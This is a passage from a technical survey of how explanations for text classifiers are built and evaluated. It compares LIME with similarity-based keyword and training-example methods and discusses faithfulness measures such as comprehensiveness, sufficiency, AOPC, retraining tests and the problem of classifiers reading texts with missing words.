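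The extra training more than doubled the CNN's cosine score on IMDB but left its accuracy at 0.90. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even though their representations give very different keywords.

### What coherence rewards

The coherence score measures whether the keywords express the sentiment the model predicted. The dictionary method looks up words that suit the label and never runs the classifier. It would still score close to 1 on IMDB, since almost any long review contains both positive and negative words.

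The score can also penalise faithful keywords. If a network used "a" and "can" to label a review positive, a list of those two words would count as incoherent when the label was correct and coherent when it was wrong, even though the network would have used the same words both times.

The coherence measure also favours LIME. Chen and Ji's LIME keywords were the words with the highest weights for the predicted label, so words that counted against the label came last. The cosine method does not favour words that support the label. For a review containing both "perfect" and "tedious", it might list both, and their sentiment values could cancel out. The measure would then rate this fuller list as incoherent but accept the kind of one-sided list that worries critics of label leakage.

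Seven graduate students also judged keywords from the study, and their scores rose after the extra training, as the automatic scores did. They saw only LIME's keywords, so their ratings do not help to compare the two methods. The experiment shows that LIME's lists usually look more like reasons for the prediction, but not which method identifies the words the networks used.

### Similarity inside LIME

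LIME uses similarity too, but only to set the proximity weights of the perturbed texts. The standard package measures how many words a perturbed text has lost. Chen and Ji compared text representations instead:

*weight(z) = exp(−d(f(x), f(z))² / σ²)*

Here *d* is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The surrogate still had to match the classifier's output for a particular label, so the explanation remained label-dependent.

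The similarity had little influence in any case. Chen and Ji set *σ²* to 10, and cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so their formula gives a perturbed text a weight of 0.90 if its vector is at right angles to the original's and 0.67 if it points in the opposite direction. Their LIME therefore weighted the 600 perturbed texts nearly equally when fitting the surrogate.

### Learning LIME's scores from the vectors

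In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) tried to use similarity to get results like LIME's with little computation. They expected words that contributed more to a prediction to have vectors closer to the text representation. Closeness correlated with LIME and SHAP scores, but they judged the correlation too weak for closeness to explain predictions.

PLEX therefore uses a small neural network trained to transform both vectors so that their cosine similarity matches the word's LIME or SHAP score. Training used about 400 sentences per label for each of four tasks: recognising emotions, fake news, fake news about COVID-19 and signs of depression. Collecting the scores took about one hour per task for LIME and three for SHAP, and training took about six more. PLEX then took about half a second to explain a short sentence, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP using only 256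 perturbed texts.

Rahulamathavan and colleagues report over 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but their detailed results are more mixed. On the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, a large difference for someone who sees only a short list. On the depression task, PLEX and SHAP gave the same sign to at least 75% of words. Excluding words with scores below 0.01 raised agreement to 91%, and excluding those below 0.05 raised it to 98%.

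Even perfect agreement with LIME would not make PLEX faithful, because PLEX would reproduce LIME's errors too. LIME's scores also depend on its settings, and changing them can reverse the sign of a word's score. A network trained on scores from one setting would not match scores from another, even for the same classifier.

Training PLEX to copy LIME adds another risk. LIME runs the classifier on variations of each new text, so it can detect an unusual response to that text. PLEX predicts LIME's scores from patterns in its training sentences, so it may give an ordinary score to a rare phrase that affects the classifier in an unusual way.

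PLEX depends on the label only indirectly, through its training. The target scores came from the classifier's outputs, but the trained network receives only the two vectors. Replacing the classifier's output layer would therefore not change PLEX's scores until PLEX was retrained.

*Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks* (Parola, Jahromi and colleagues) makes the explanation depend more directly on the label. The method starts with the token closest to the text representation, adds the others in order of similarity, and runs the classifier on each partial text. A partial text gets more weight if the classifier gives the chosen label nearly the same probability as for the full text, and if its prediction differs from those for the other partial texts. The method therefore again requires extra classifier runs on incomplete texts.

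In a pilot study on film reviews, this method gave tokens in passages that people had marked as relevant an average importance of 0.74, while LIME gave them 0.31. For tokens outside those passages, the averages were 0.34 and 0.01. The method covered more of the relevant text, but also much more of the rest. Parola and colleagues measured only plausibility, which is this agreement with people.

### Showing similar training examples

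The second kind of similarity-based explanation shows whole training texts whose vectors are closest to that of the new text. For a review that the classifier labels positive, it might show three training reviews that people labelled positive. Readers can compare complete texts rather than guess how a few scattered words fit together. Unlike a keyword list, the examples can also expose mistakes in the training labels.

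Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, notes that several neighbours also give a rough idea of confidence. The prediction looks secure if they all have the same label and doubtful if their labels are mixed. But the neighbours are a surrogate for the classifier unless it works by comparing neighbours. Most classifiers tend to give similar texts the same label, but every boundary between labels must separate some texts that are close together.

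People also need to understand why two cases count as similar. Hüllermeier gives the example of a mathematics journal placed in quality category B because a similar journal is in B. The first journal's manager might reasonably ask whether the remaining difference between the two is enough to put theirs in category A. Similarity is even harder to explain for text representations, because the distance combines hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning.

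### The identical class test

Hanawa and colleagues proposed the identical class test as a minimal requirement for such explanations. The most similar training example should have the label that the model predicted for the new input. An explanation that fails this test could, for example, justify classifying an image as a cat by its similarity to an image of a dog.

They tested several ways to measure similarity. Some compare representations, while others compare gradients, which describe how each of the network's parameters would have to change to make an example's label more probable. Another, the influence function, estimates how much worse the model would do on the new input if it had been trained without a particular example. The table shows how often the closest example had the predicted label. The text results are for a recurrent network that sorted questions into six categories (TREC)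 or news into four (AGNews), and the averages also cover images and tabular data.

| Similarity measure | TREC | AGNews | Average, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| Cosine, text representations | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Euclidean distance, text representations | 89% | 84% | 88% |
| Dot product, text representations | 93% | 89% | 58% |
| Influence function | 29% | 24% | 37% |
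| Dot product, gradients | 49% | 76% | 70% |
| Cosine, gradients | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

Comparing representations worked much better than comparing raw inputs, which is evidence for an indirect link between similarity and labels. Training had brought texts with the same label closer together, but the nearest news article still had a different label 15% of the time.

The dot product's low average comes from a few examples with very long vectors. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so a long vector can score highest even if it points in a rather different direction. The same few examples then appear as explanations for many unrelated inputs. Influence functions had the same fault. The problem did not occur with the text representations in this experiment, perhaps because this kind of recurrent network outputs only numbers between −1 and 1, which limits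 the vectors' length.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, the only measure that did well on all their tests. They also show why it does well on this one. For a simple linear classifier, it equals the product of two cosines:

*similarity = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)*

The vector *r* is the classifier's list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label, or for the predicted label if the example is the new input. With two labels, *cos(r, r′)* is +1 if the two examples have the same label and −1 otherwise. The formula also applies to a neural network if the comparison covers only the output layer's weights, with text representations in place of *x* and *x′*.

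Suppose a review predicted to be positive has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a negative training review and 0.2 to a positive one. The gradient measure scores them −0.9 and +0.2, so it ranks the positive review higher even though the negative one is much more similar. The measure passes the identical class test largely because it is label-dependent.

Using the label is only part of the gradient measure's advantage. Hanawa and colleagues also merged the original categories at random into two labels and checked whether the closest example came from the same original category. The gradient measure succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the cosine of the representations. Comparing only *r* and *r′* did no better than chance, so the gradient measure's higher score must have come from the rest of the gradient.

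Hanawa and colleagues treat the identical class test as a test of plausibility, so an explanation can fail it and still be faithful. If a classifier gives a review a 55% probability of being positive, its closest neighbour may well be negative, and showing that neighbour would correctly indicate that the review is near the decision boundary. A measure that always returns an example with the predicted label hides this, as a one-sided keyword list does.

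### Similar examples and influential examples

A person shown a training example as an explanation may assume that it caused the prediction. Researchers can test this by removing the example and retraining the model. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with groups of examples in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They trained BERT on SST and on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. For each of 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much the probability of the originally predicted label fell on average.

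| Examples removed | SST, 50 | SST, 500 | MNLI, 50 | MNLI, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Closest by cosine similarity | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Closest by Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Highest influence function | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Highest gradient cosine | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Similar examples mattered as a group. Removing 500 of them did about as much damage on SST as removing those chosen by the more elaborate methods, although it usually did less on MNLI. But removing 50 had little effect, so the two or three examples a reader would see probably made almost no difference by themselves. Similarity and gradient rankings were only modestly correlated, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues state that nothing guarantees that similarity reflects influence.

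Similarity-based explanations are much faster to compute than influence functions. Computing influence functions over the top five layers of BERT took about five minutes for one text, or six days for the whole SST test set. Finding the most similar examples took about 0.2 seconds for the entire set.

Similarity-based explanations can also reveal shortcuts that a classifier has learned. Models trained on MNLI often predict that one sentence follows from another merely because they share words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected such errors and examined the training pairs that each method gave as explanations. On average, the closest pair by cosine similarity had a word overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random pairs and 0.43 for pairs chosen by influence functions. The overlap was only 0.38 when they used vectors from a separate, general-purpose model. The high overlap therefore came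 from the classifier's own representation, and a person looking at these examples could have spotted the shortcut.

Studies of larger models also favour similarity. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that representation similarity was better than influence functions at finding training examples of the same class in all three of its benchmarks. This test is close to the identical class test, so it has the same weakness as a measure of influence. The study also trained models on the examples each method selected. Those chosen by similarity gave better models on two benchmarks and equally good ones on the third. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trained the representation specifically to estimate influence. This representation outperformed a leading gradient-based method that needed 48 times as much storage.

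*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a more limited claim. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", it presents retrieved training texts that the model represents as similar to its output, without claiming that they influenced the output. Such an explanation can be entirely accurate about the model's representation, provided that readers do not take the retrieved texts to be the cause of the prediction.

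### Letting the neighbours decide

A classifier can also be built so that similar examples determine its predictions. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, then discard its output layer. In one version, a new text gets the most common label among the training texts whose vectors are closest to its own. Those neighbours are then the basis for the prediction, and their labels connect the explanation to the predicted label, which the cosine formula does not do.

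On two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another, this design and two related ones were about as accurate as the original networks. The differences were statistically significant in 12% to 27% of the comparisons, and in some of those the new design was more accurate. But the new classifier and the original can disagree about a text, and the neighbours explain only the new one. Su and colleagues do not claim to explain the original network.

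The explanation is also complete only if it includes every neighbour that voted. Suppose the five closest reviews decide the label, and three are positive and two negative. If the two negative reviews are the closest, a program that shows only the top two will explain a positive prediction with two negative reviews.

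## How faithfulness is measured, and how LIME scores

Researchers measure faithfulness by checking how well LIME's surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs, deleting the keywords and recording how the prediction changes, trying a method on models whose workings they already know, or training a new model on texts without the keywords. Each test has its own assumptions, and LIME does well on some and badly on others.

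### Local fit

Local fit is the cheapest test, because LIME has already run the classifier on all the texts it needs. Written out, the *R²* that the lime package reports is:

*R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) · (f(z) − m)²*

Here *m* is the weighted average of the outputs. For "not good", the probabilities of "positive" for the four texts are 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. With equal weights, *m* is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.26. The surrogate is off by 0.15 on every text, so its squared errors add up to 0.09, and *R²* is 1 − 0.09/0.26, or about 0.65.

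*R²* rises to nearly 1 with the default proximity weights and each text counted once. A user could therefore raise the score just by changing the bandwidth.

LIME can find the right words and still fit the model poorly. An example is the model that returns 1 for reviews with "food", or with both "about" and "everything". In a long review, with all perturbed texts counting equally, LIME gives weight to exactly those three words. But *R²* is only about 0.81, because a weighted sum cannot express the model's rule.

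Methods without a surrogate have no local fit. A measure called infidelity extends the idea to any method that gives each word a weight. Researchers delete some words, add up their weights, and compare the sum with the actual fall in the label's probability:

*infidelity = average of (sum of the deleted words' weights − fall in probability)²*

Faithfulness correlation is less strict and requires only that larger sums of attribution scores go with larger falls in the model's output. Both measures suit models in which the effects of words roughly add up.

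### Deleting or keeping the keywords

The most common tests need only the keywords, not their weights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) defined two of them in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language tasks. For a text *x* with predicted label *ŷ*:

*comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without the keywords)*

*sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | the keywords alone)*

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The label stays fixed throughout, as Shanklin and colleagues specify, even if the classifier would give the shortened text a different one. For "not good", the predicted label is "negative", with a probability of 0.8:

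| Keyword | "Negative" without it | Comprehensiveness | "Negative" with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

"Not" is the better keyword on both tests. The two tests always rank the words in a two-word text the same way, because deleting one word is the same as keeping the other, but their rankings can differ for longer texts.

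These scores depend on how many words the list contains, so researchers often average them over several lengths. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, used the top 10% to 50% in steps of ten. The average fall is known as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If the test deletes one word at a time, up to *L* words, it is

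*AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without the top k words)]*, summing over *k* from 0 to *L*

Deleting "not" and then "good" produces falls of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, so that ranking has an AOPC of 0.33. The reverse ranking produces falls of 0, 0.2 and 0.3 and has an AOPC of 0.17.

Decision-flip tests count how many words researchers must delete before the predicted label changes. Deleting "not" changes the label from "negative" to "positive", but deleting "good" doesn't. These tests work for classifiers that return only a label, but they miss any effect too small to change it.

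Studies also differ in details that affect the scores. El Kacemi and colleagues replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them, and they measured the size of the change in probability but not its direction. By that measure, a word can score well because masking it made the model more confident. All these tests assume that the classifier's response to an incomplete text shows how it used the words in the complete one. That assumption is doubtful for a classifier trained only on whole sentences.

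### Models with known answers

A more direct approach is to test an explanation method on a model whose important words are already known. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports such a test on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. The models were decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review. Each explanation method listed ten words, and its score was the share of the model's words that it found. LIME found over 90% of them for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did badly on the decision trees because removing one word often had no effect.

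This result is good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple model uses, given 15,000 perturbed texts, three times the package's default. But the score does not penalise extra words. If a decision tree used four words, an explanation that listed those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, extended the approach to neural networks. They added artificial tokens to some of the training texts so that the tokens determined the label, then trained classifiers and checked that the classifiers had learned this shortcut. A faithful method should rank the added tokens first. Some popular methods, in their usual configurations, did poorly even with the simplest shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for every new combination of task and model.

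A planted token decides the label by itself, so it belongs on the list of important words, whatever a person would think of it. This also makes it unusually easy to find. A method that finds planted tokens may still fail on an ordinary review, where the prediction depends on many words with small effects.

### Retraining

Another way to deal with incomplete texts is to train a model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this kind for images, called ROAR (remove and retrain). In the text version, researchers remove a method's top-ranked words from all the training and test texts, then train a new classifier on the incomplete training texts. If the method found important words, the new classifier should be less accurate than one trained after random words were removed.

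However, the new classifier differs from the one that the method explained. Suppose many reviews contain both "perfect" and "wonderful", and the original classifier used only "perfect". A new classifier trained without "perfect" can use "wonderful" instead and be just as accurate, so the test would wrongly suggest that "perfect" did not matter. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by recomputing the explanations after each round of removal, so that a later round would remove "wonderful". They compared four methods on eight datasets and found that the results depended on both the model and the task.

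Label-dependent methods can also reveal the label through the words they remove. If a method removes "perfect" from positive reviews and "tedious" from negative ones, a review that contained both words keeps only the one that contradicts its label. The new classifier can learn this pattern and use it to predict the label.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) instead trained the original classifier on texts with random words masked. They could then explain and test the same model, and masked texts resembled its training data. Across 16 datasets and nine explanation methods, the methods that mask words themselves became consistently more faithful by this test. The approach requires control over training, so it cannot test a classifier someone else has already trained on whole texts.

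### Agreement with people is a different test

Some studies compare an explanation's keywords with words that people marked as important and present the result as faithfulness. *LIME-LLM* does this under the name "local explanation fidelity". Its main measure is the probability that a method scores a marked word higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. On 50 sentences from the SST-2 film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.68 and ordinary LIME about 0.51. On 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are acceptable, LIME-LLM scored 0.60 and ordinary LIME about 0.25.

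These scores measure plausibility. They may also favour LIME-LLM for a reason unrelated to the classifier. A language model writes its perturbed texts, and the method deliberately masks words that seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, which people would probably mark too.

LIME's score of 0.25 is odd because a random ranking would score 0.5. LIME may have explained the wrong label. CoLA labels acceptable sentences 1, and the lime package explains label 1 by default, but the test included only unacceptable sentences. Explaining the wrong label would reverse the signs of LIME's weights and therefore its ranking. If so, correcting the signs would raise LIME's score to about 0.75, well above LIME-LLM's. The same mistake on SST-2 would reverse the signs for only the negative half of the sentences and give a score near 0.5, which matches LIME's result there. This is only a guess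 from the pattern of scores, but checking which label the software explained would confirm it or rule it out.

### Deletion methods on deletion tests

Leave-one-out deletion, also called occlusion, ranks words by how much the probability falls when each one is deleted. For a one-word list, comprehensiveness measures the same fall, so occlusion gets the highest possible score by definition, and the test cannot show whether it is a good method.

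With infidelity, the result depends on which deletions the test includes. For the label "negative", occlusion gives "not" a weight of 0.7 and "good" 0.2, while LIME with equal weighting gives them 0.4 and −0.1. Their infidelity scores, where lower is better, are:

| Deletions included | Occlusion | LIME, texts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each word by itself | 0 | 0.09 |
| Each word by itself, and both together | 0.12 | 0.06 |

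Occlusion's weights exactly predict the effect of deleting one word, but they predict a fall of 0.9 when both words are deleted. The actual fall is 0.3, which is what LIME's weights predict. Each method does better on the kind of deletion it used to compute its weights.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a network to produce explanations that do well on such tests. The training rewarded weights that correlated with the effects of deletion. It also used explanations from existing methods, after discarding any that did badly on at least one of ten faithfulness tests. Guo and colleagues then used the same ten tests to compare DeepFaith with eight other methods on text. DeepFaith had the best average rank in all four comparisons, although occlusion tied with it in two.

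DeepFaith's high rank is weak evidence that it would also do well on an independent test, such as finding planted shortcuts. Training for a test is reasonable if the test measures what users need, but the comparison cannot show whether it does.

### What following one label does to similarity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in the probability of a single label. LIME takes that probability as an input, but Chen and Ji's similarity method does not, so it may choose words that support another label or affect no label.

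The invented film reviews used to illustrate label leakage show the size of the handicap. The probability of "positive" was 55% with both "perfect" and "tedious", 90% with only "perfect" and 10% with only "tedious". Suppose it is 50% with neither word. For a review with both words, two possible lists then score as follows:

| List | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect", "the" | 0.45 | −0.35 |
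| "perfect", "tedious" | 0.05 | 0 |

The list with an irrelevant word scores better on both tests. It leaves out the evidence against the label, so deleting its words lowers the probability a lot, and keeping only its words raises the probability above its original value. The second list contains everything the classifier used, but the effects of its two words nearly cancel out. A similarity-based method that returned both words would score worse than a method that returned only supporting words.

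A fairer comparison would keep only the keywords, measure the probabilities of all the labels, and treat any change as an error. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.41 for the list with "the" and 0 for the list with "tedious", so the ranking of the two lists reverses. Comprehensiveness is harder to fix. Deleting both words together hardly changes any probability, so the test would also have to delete each word separately.

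Researchers would also need to tell whether a similarity-based method lost because it used similarity or because it lacked the label. They could run each word through the network alone, as Chen and Ji do, but rank the words by the probability of the predicted label instead of by cosine similarity. This version would have the best possible sufficiency for one-word lists, for the same reason that occlusion has the best comprehensiveness. The comparison would therefore need a test that neither method resembles, such as planted shortcuts. Both methods should return the same number of words, and a list of random words would provide a baseline for each score.

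When a user wants an explanation of the text representation instead of the prediction, the right test is to remove the keywords and measure how far the vector moves.

### Scores from different classifiers

Deletion scores also depend on how much the classifier's probabilities change when words are removed, regardless of how good the explanation is. For "not good", the two possible rankings had AOPC scores of 0.33 and 0.17. A second classifier might also give the phrase a 0.8 probability of being negative, but give 0.7 without "good", 0.6 without "not" and 0.6 without either. The better ranking again puts "not" first, but its AOPC is only 0.13, which is lower than the score of the worse ranking for the first classifier.

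Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction in *Normalized AOPC*. They find the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could get for a given model and text, then place the actual score between them:

*normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)*

The best ranking gets 1 and the worst gets 0 for both classifiers. Edin and colleagues found that this correction can radically change comparisons between models. Finding the exact best and worst scores is practical only for short texts, because even ten words can be ranked in over 3.6 million ways.

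The problem affects recent studies. El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a classifier of court judgments, with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Its classification score barely changed, from 0.670 to 0.656, but SHAP's sufficiency, measured by keeping the top 5% of tokens, rose from 0.128 to 0.170. It rose by a similar amount when they paired the words in the penalty at random, so the attempt to reduce stereotyping was not the cause. They conclude that the training made the explanations less faithful.

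Another possibility is that the new model reacts differently to masked text. For the original model, sufficiency was 0.129 with 1% of the tokens kept (about five) and 0.128 with 10% kept (about 51). These scores are nearly identical, which suggests that they depend more on the masking than on which words SHAP selected.

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and SHAP on eight datasets. The scores often got worse even when accuracy stayed about the same, so accuracy does not predict explanation scores. But removing layers may have changed the highest and lowest scores any explanation could get, so we cannot conclude from the unnormalised scores that LIME became worse at finding the words each model used.

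### How LIME has scored

In one of the broadest recent comparisons, Guo and colleagues explained the predictions of a recurrent network (LSTM) and a transformer on IMDb film reviews and AGNews articles. They used occlusion, Kernel SHAP (the regression version of SHAP), and methods based on gradients, which measure how the output would respond to tiny changes in a token's vector. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the text, and Gradient SHAP averages them over random points.

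The table shows two of their ten measures. Insertion is the average probability of the label as the top-ranked tokens are added to a blank input, so higher is better. Deletion is the average probability of the label as those tokens are removed from the text, so lower is better.

| Method | IMDb, LSTM: insertion | Deletion | IMDb, transformer: insertion | Deletion | AGNews, LSTM: insertion | Deletion |
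|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

LIME always did better than occlusion on insertion but much worse on deletion. Its average rank over all ten measures was the worst of the nine methods for both IMDb classifiers, fourth best for the AGNews LSTM and fifth best for the AGNews transformer.

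These results are weak evidence of how LIME performs in normal use, because Guo and colleagues gave it only ten perturbed texts, compared with the package's default of 5,000. The IMDb inputs had up to 500 tokens, and ten outputs cannot determine hundreds of separate weights. Kernel SHAP had the same limit. Occlusion ran the classifier once for every token, so it had far more information about each review.

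An easier task gave LIME a much better result. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, explained a linear classifier of IMDb reviews that was 86% accurate. They measured faithfulness correlation on 50 reviews and varied how many of the most common words the classifier could use:

| Method | 100 words | 1,000 words | Seconds per explanation, 1,000 words |
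|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| SHAP | −0.10 | 0.78 | 40.2 |
| QII | −0.03 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Quantitative input influence (QII) measures the effect of replacing a feature's value independently of the others. With 10,000 words, LIME scored 0.92. SHAP needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available, and QII took too long.

A linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of its words, the same form as LIME's surrogate, so LIME was likely to score high on faithfulness. The comparison with SHAP is less reliable. SHAP's score jumped from −0.10 to 0.78 when the vocabulary changed, which suggests that the measure or the set-up was unstable, and LIME itself scored −0.02 with only ten words.

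Results for neural classifiers vary more. On hospital discharge summaries, LIME, SHAP and SHAP-KL had nearly identical inclusion curves. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), an older and influential comparison, tested LIME, occlusion, a Shapley method and several gradient-based methods on three tasks and three kinds of network. The gradient-based methods did best overall, but the criteria included agreement with human-marked words as well as faithfulness.

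The evidence therefore does not support a general ranking of LIME against occlusion, SHAP and gradients. There is reason to check how many perturbed texts LIME used before accepting a low score, and whether the classifier was linear before accepting a high one.

### When two tests disagree

Even with plenty of perturbed texts and a single classifier, two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an invented model that has four features, which we can treat as the words A, B, C and D. The model gives the whole text a probability of 1. Deleting A lowers this by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. They compare three sets of weights and use the two highest-weighted words as keywords:

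| Weights for A, B, C, D | Keywords | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The infidelity test deletes one word at a time, so the weights that match the single deletions have zero error. But C and D matter much more together than separately. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.05, which gives that pair the highest comprehensiveness. B and C score best when they are the only words left. The example uses no random sampling and every score is exact, so more careful measurement would not remove the conflict.

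Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests check different claims. Infidelity checks whether the weights predict how the output will change. Comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction depended on the keywords, and sufficiency checks whether the keywords are enough to support it.

They therefore propose that researchers state three choices and justify them by how people will use the explanation: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Sufficiency suits a person who will read only the keywords, because those words need to support the same prediction as the full text. Comprehensiveness is more useful to someone looking for words whose removal would change the prediction.

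Their main example shows that purpose does not always determine the choice. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons that a lender gives a rejected applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

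If the notice should help applicants find errors or improve their chances, this is a strong objection to the Shapley ranking. But measuring each factor separately also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and so neither appears important. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender's purpose supports comparing applicants with someone close to the approval threshold but does not settle how to treat factors that act together.

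Their proposal covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs, so it gives no guidance on when to prefer retraining. It also lets a developer who has seen all the scores choose the purpose that favours their own method. Stating the purpose and the test before running the comparison would prevent this.

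## Whether texts with missing words show how the model reads whole texts

LIME and most faithfulness tests assume that a classifier uses the words left in a damaged text as it did when the text was complete. Suppose two sentiment classifiers give these probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "I saw this movie" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
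| "I hate this movie" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I this movie" | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two classifiers agree on every whole sentence, but leave-one-out deletion gives "like" a weight of 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B. The difference comes entirely from their outputs on "I this movie", a fragment that was not in either classifier's training data.

LIME fits its surrogate to the classifier's outputs on off-distribution texts with missing words. Its weights may therefore describe how the classifier handles fragments rather than how it reads the whole text. This objection applies more strongly to LIME than to leave-one-out deletion, because most of LIME's perturbed texts are missing many words. A high *R²* does not answer the objection, because LIME measures local fit on the same fragments.

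How unfamiliar the fragments are to a classifier depends on its training data. The SST-2 collection of film reviews includes phrases as well as whole sentences, so a classifier trained on it has been trained on plenty of incomplete text. But those phrases are unbroken stretches of words, while LIME's fragments have gaps where words were removed.

### How classifiers behave on fragments

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much deleting words reduced the accuracy of three BERT classifiers. One labelled film-review sentences (SST), one judged how two sentences were related (e-SNLI), and one checked answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC).

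| Texts | Whole texts | One word deleted | LIME's perturbed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.8% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| e-SNLI | 90.9% | 86.0% | 65.2% |
| MultiRC | 69.1% | 68.0% | 51.3% |

The large drops in the last column don't prove the objection. A person who saw half the words of a review would also make more mistakes, because words like "perfect" or "tedious" might be missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, separated the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input by removing the same random words in five ways. Replacing the words with BERT's mask token, or blocking the network's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting them, as LIME does by default, lowered one classifier's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Setting their vectors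 to zero lowered another classifier's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did. The remaining words were the same each time, so lost information cannot explain these differences.

They then trained new classifiers on random fragments as well as whole texts. These were up to 22.9 points more accurate on fragments than the standard classifiers, and how the words were removed hardly mattered anymore. Training cannot restore missing words, so much of the original loss of accuracy must have come from the standard classifiers' unfamiliarity with fragments.

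The extra training also changed LIME's scores. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, for 500 texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Standard classifier | Also trained on fragments |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 |

Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across the study's six datasets. Standard classifiers may be more sensitive to missing words, so this does not show that LIME became worse at finding the words that mattered.

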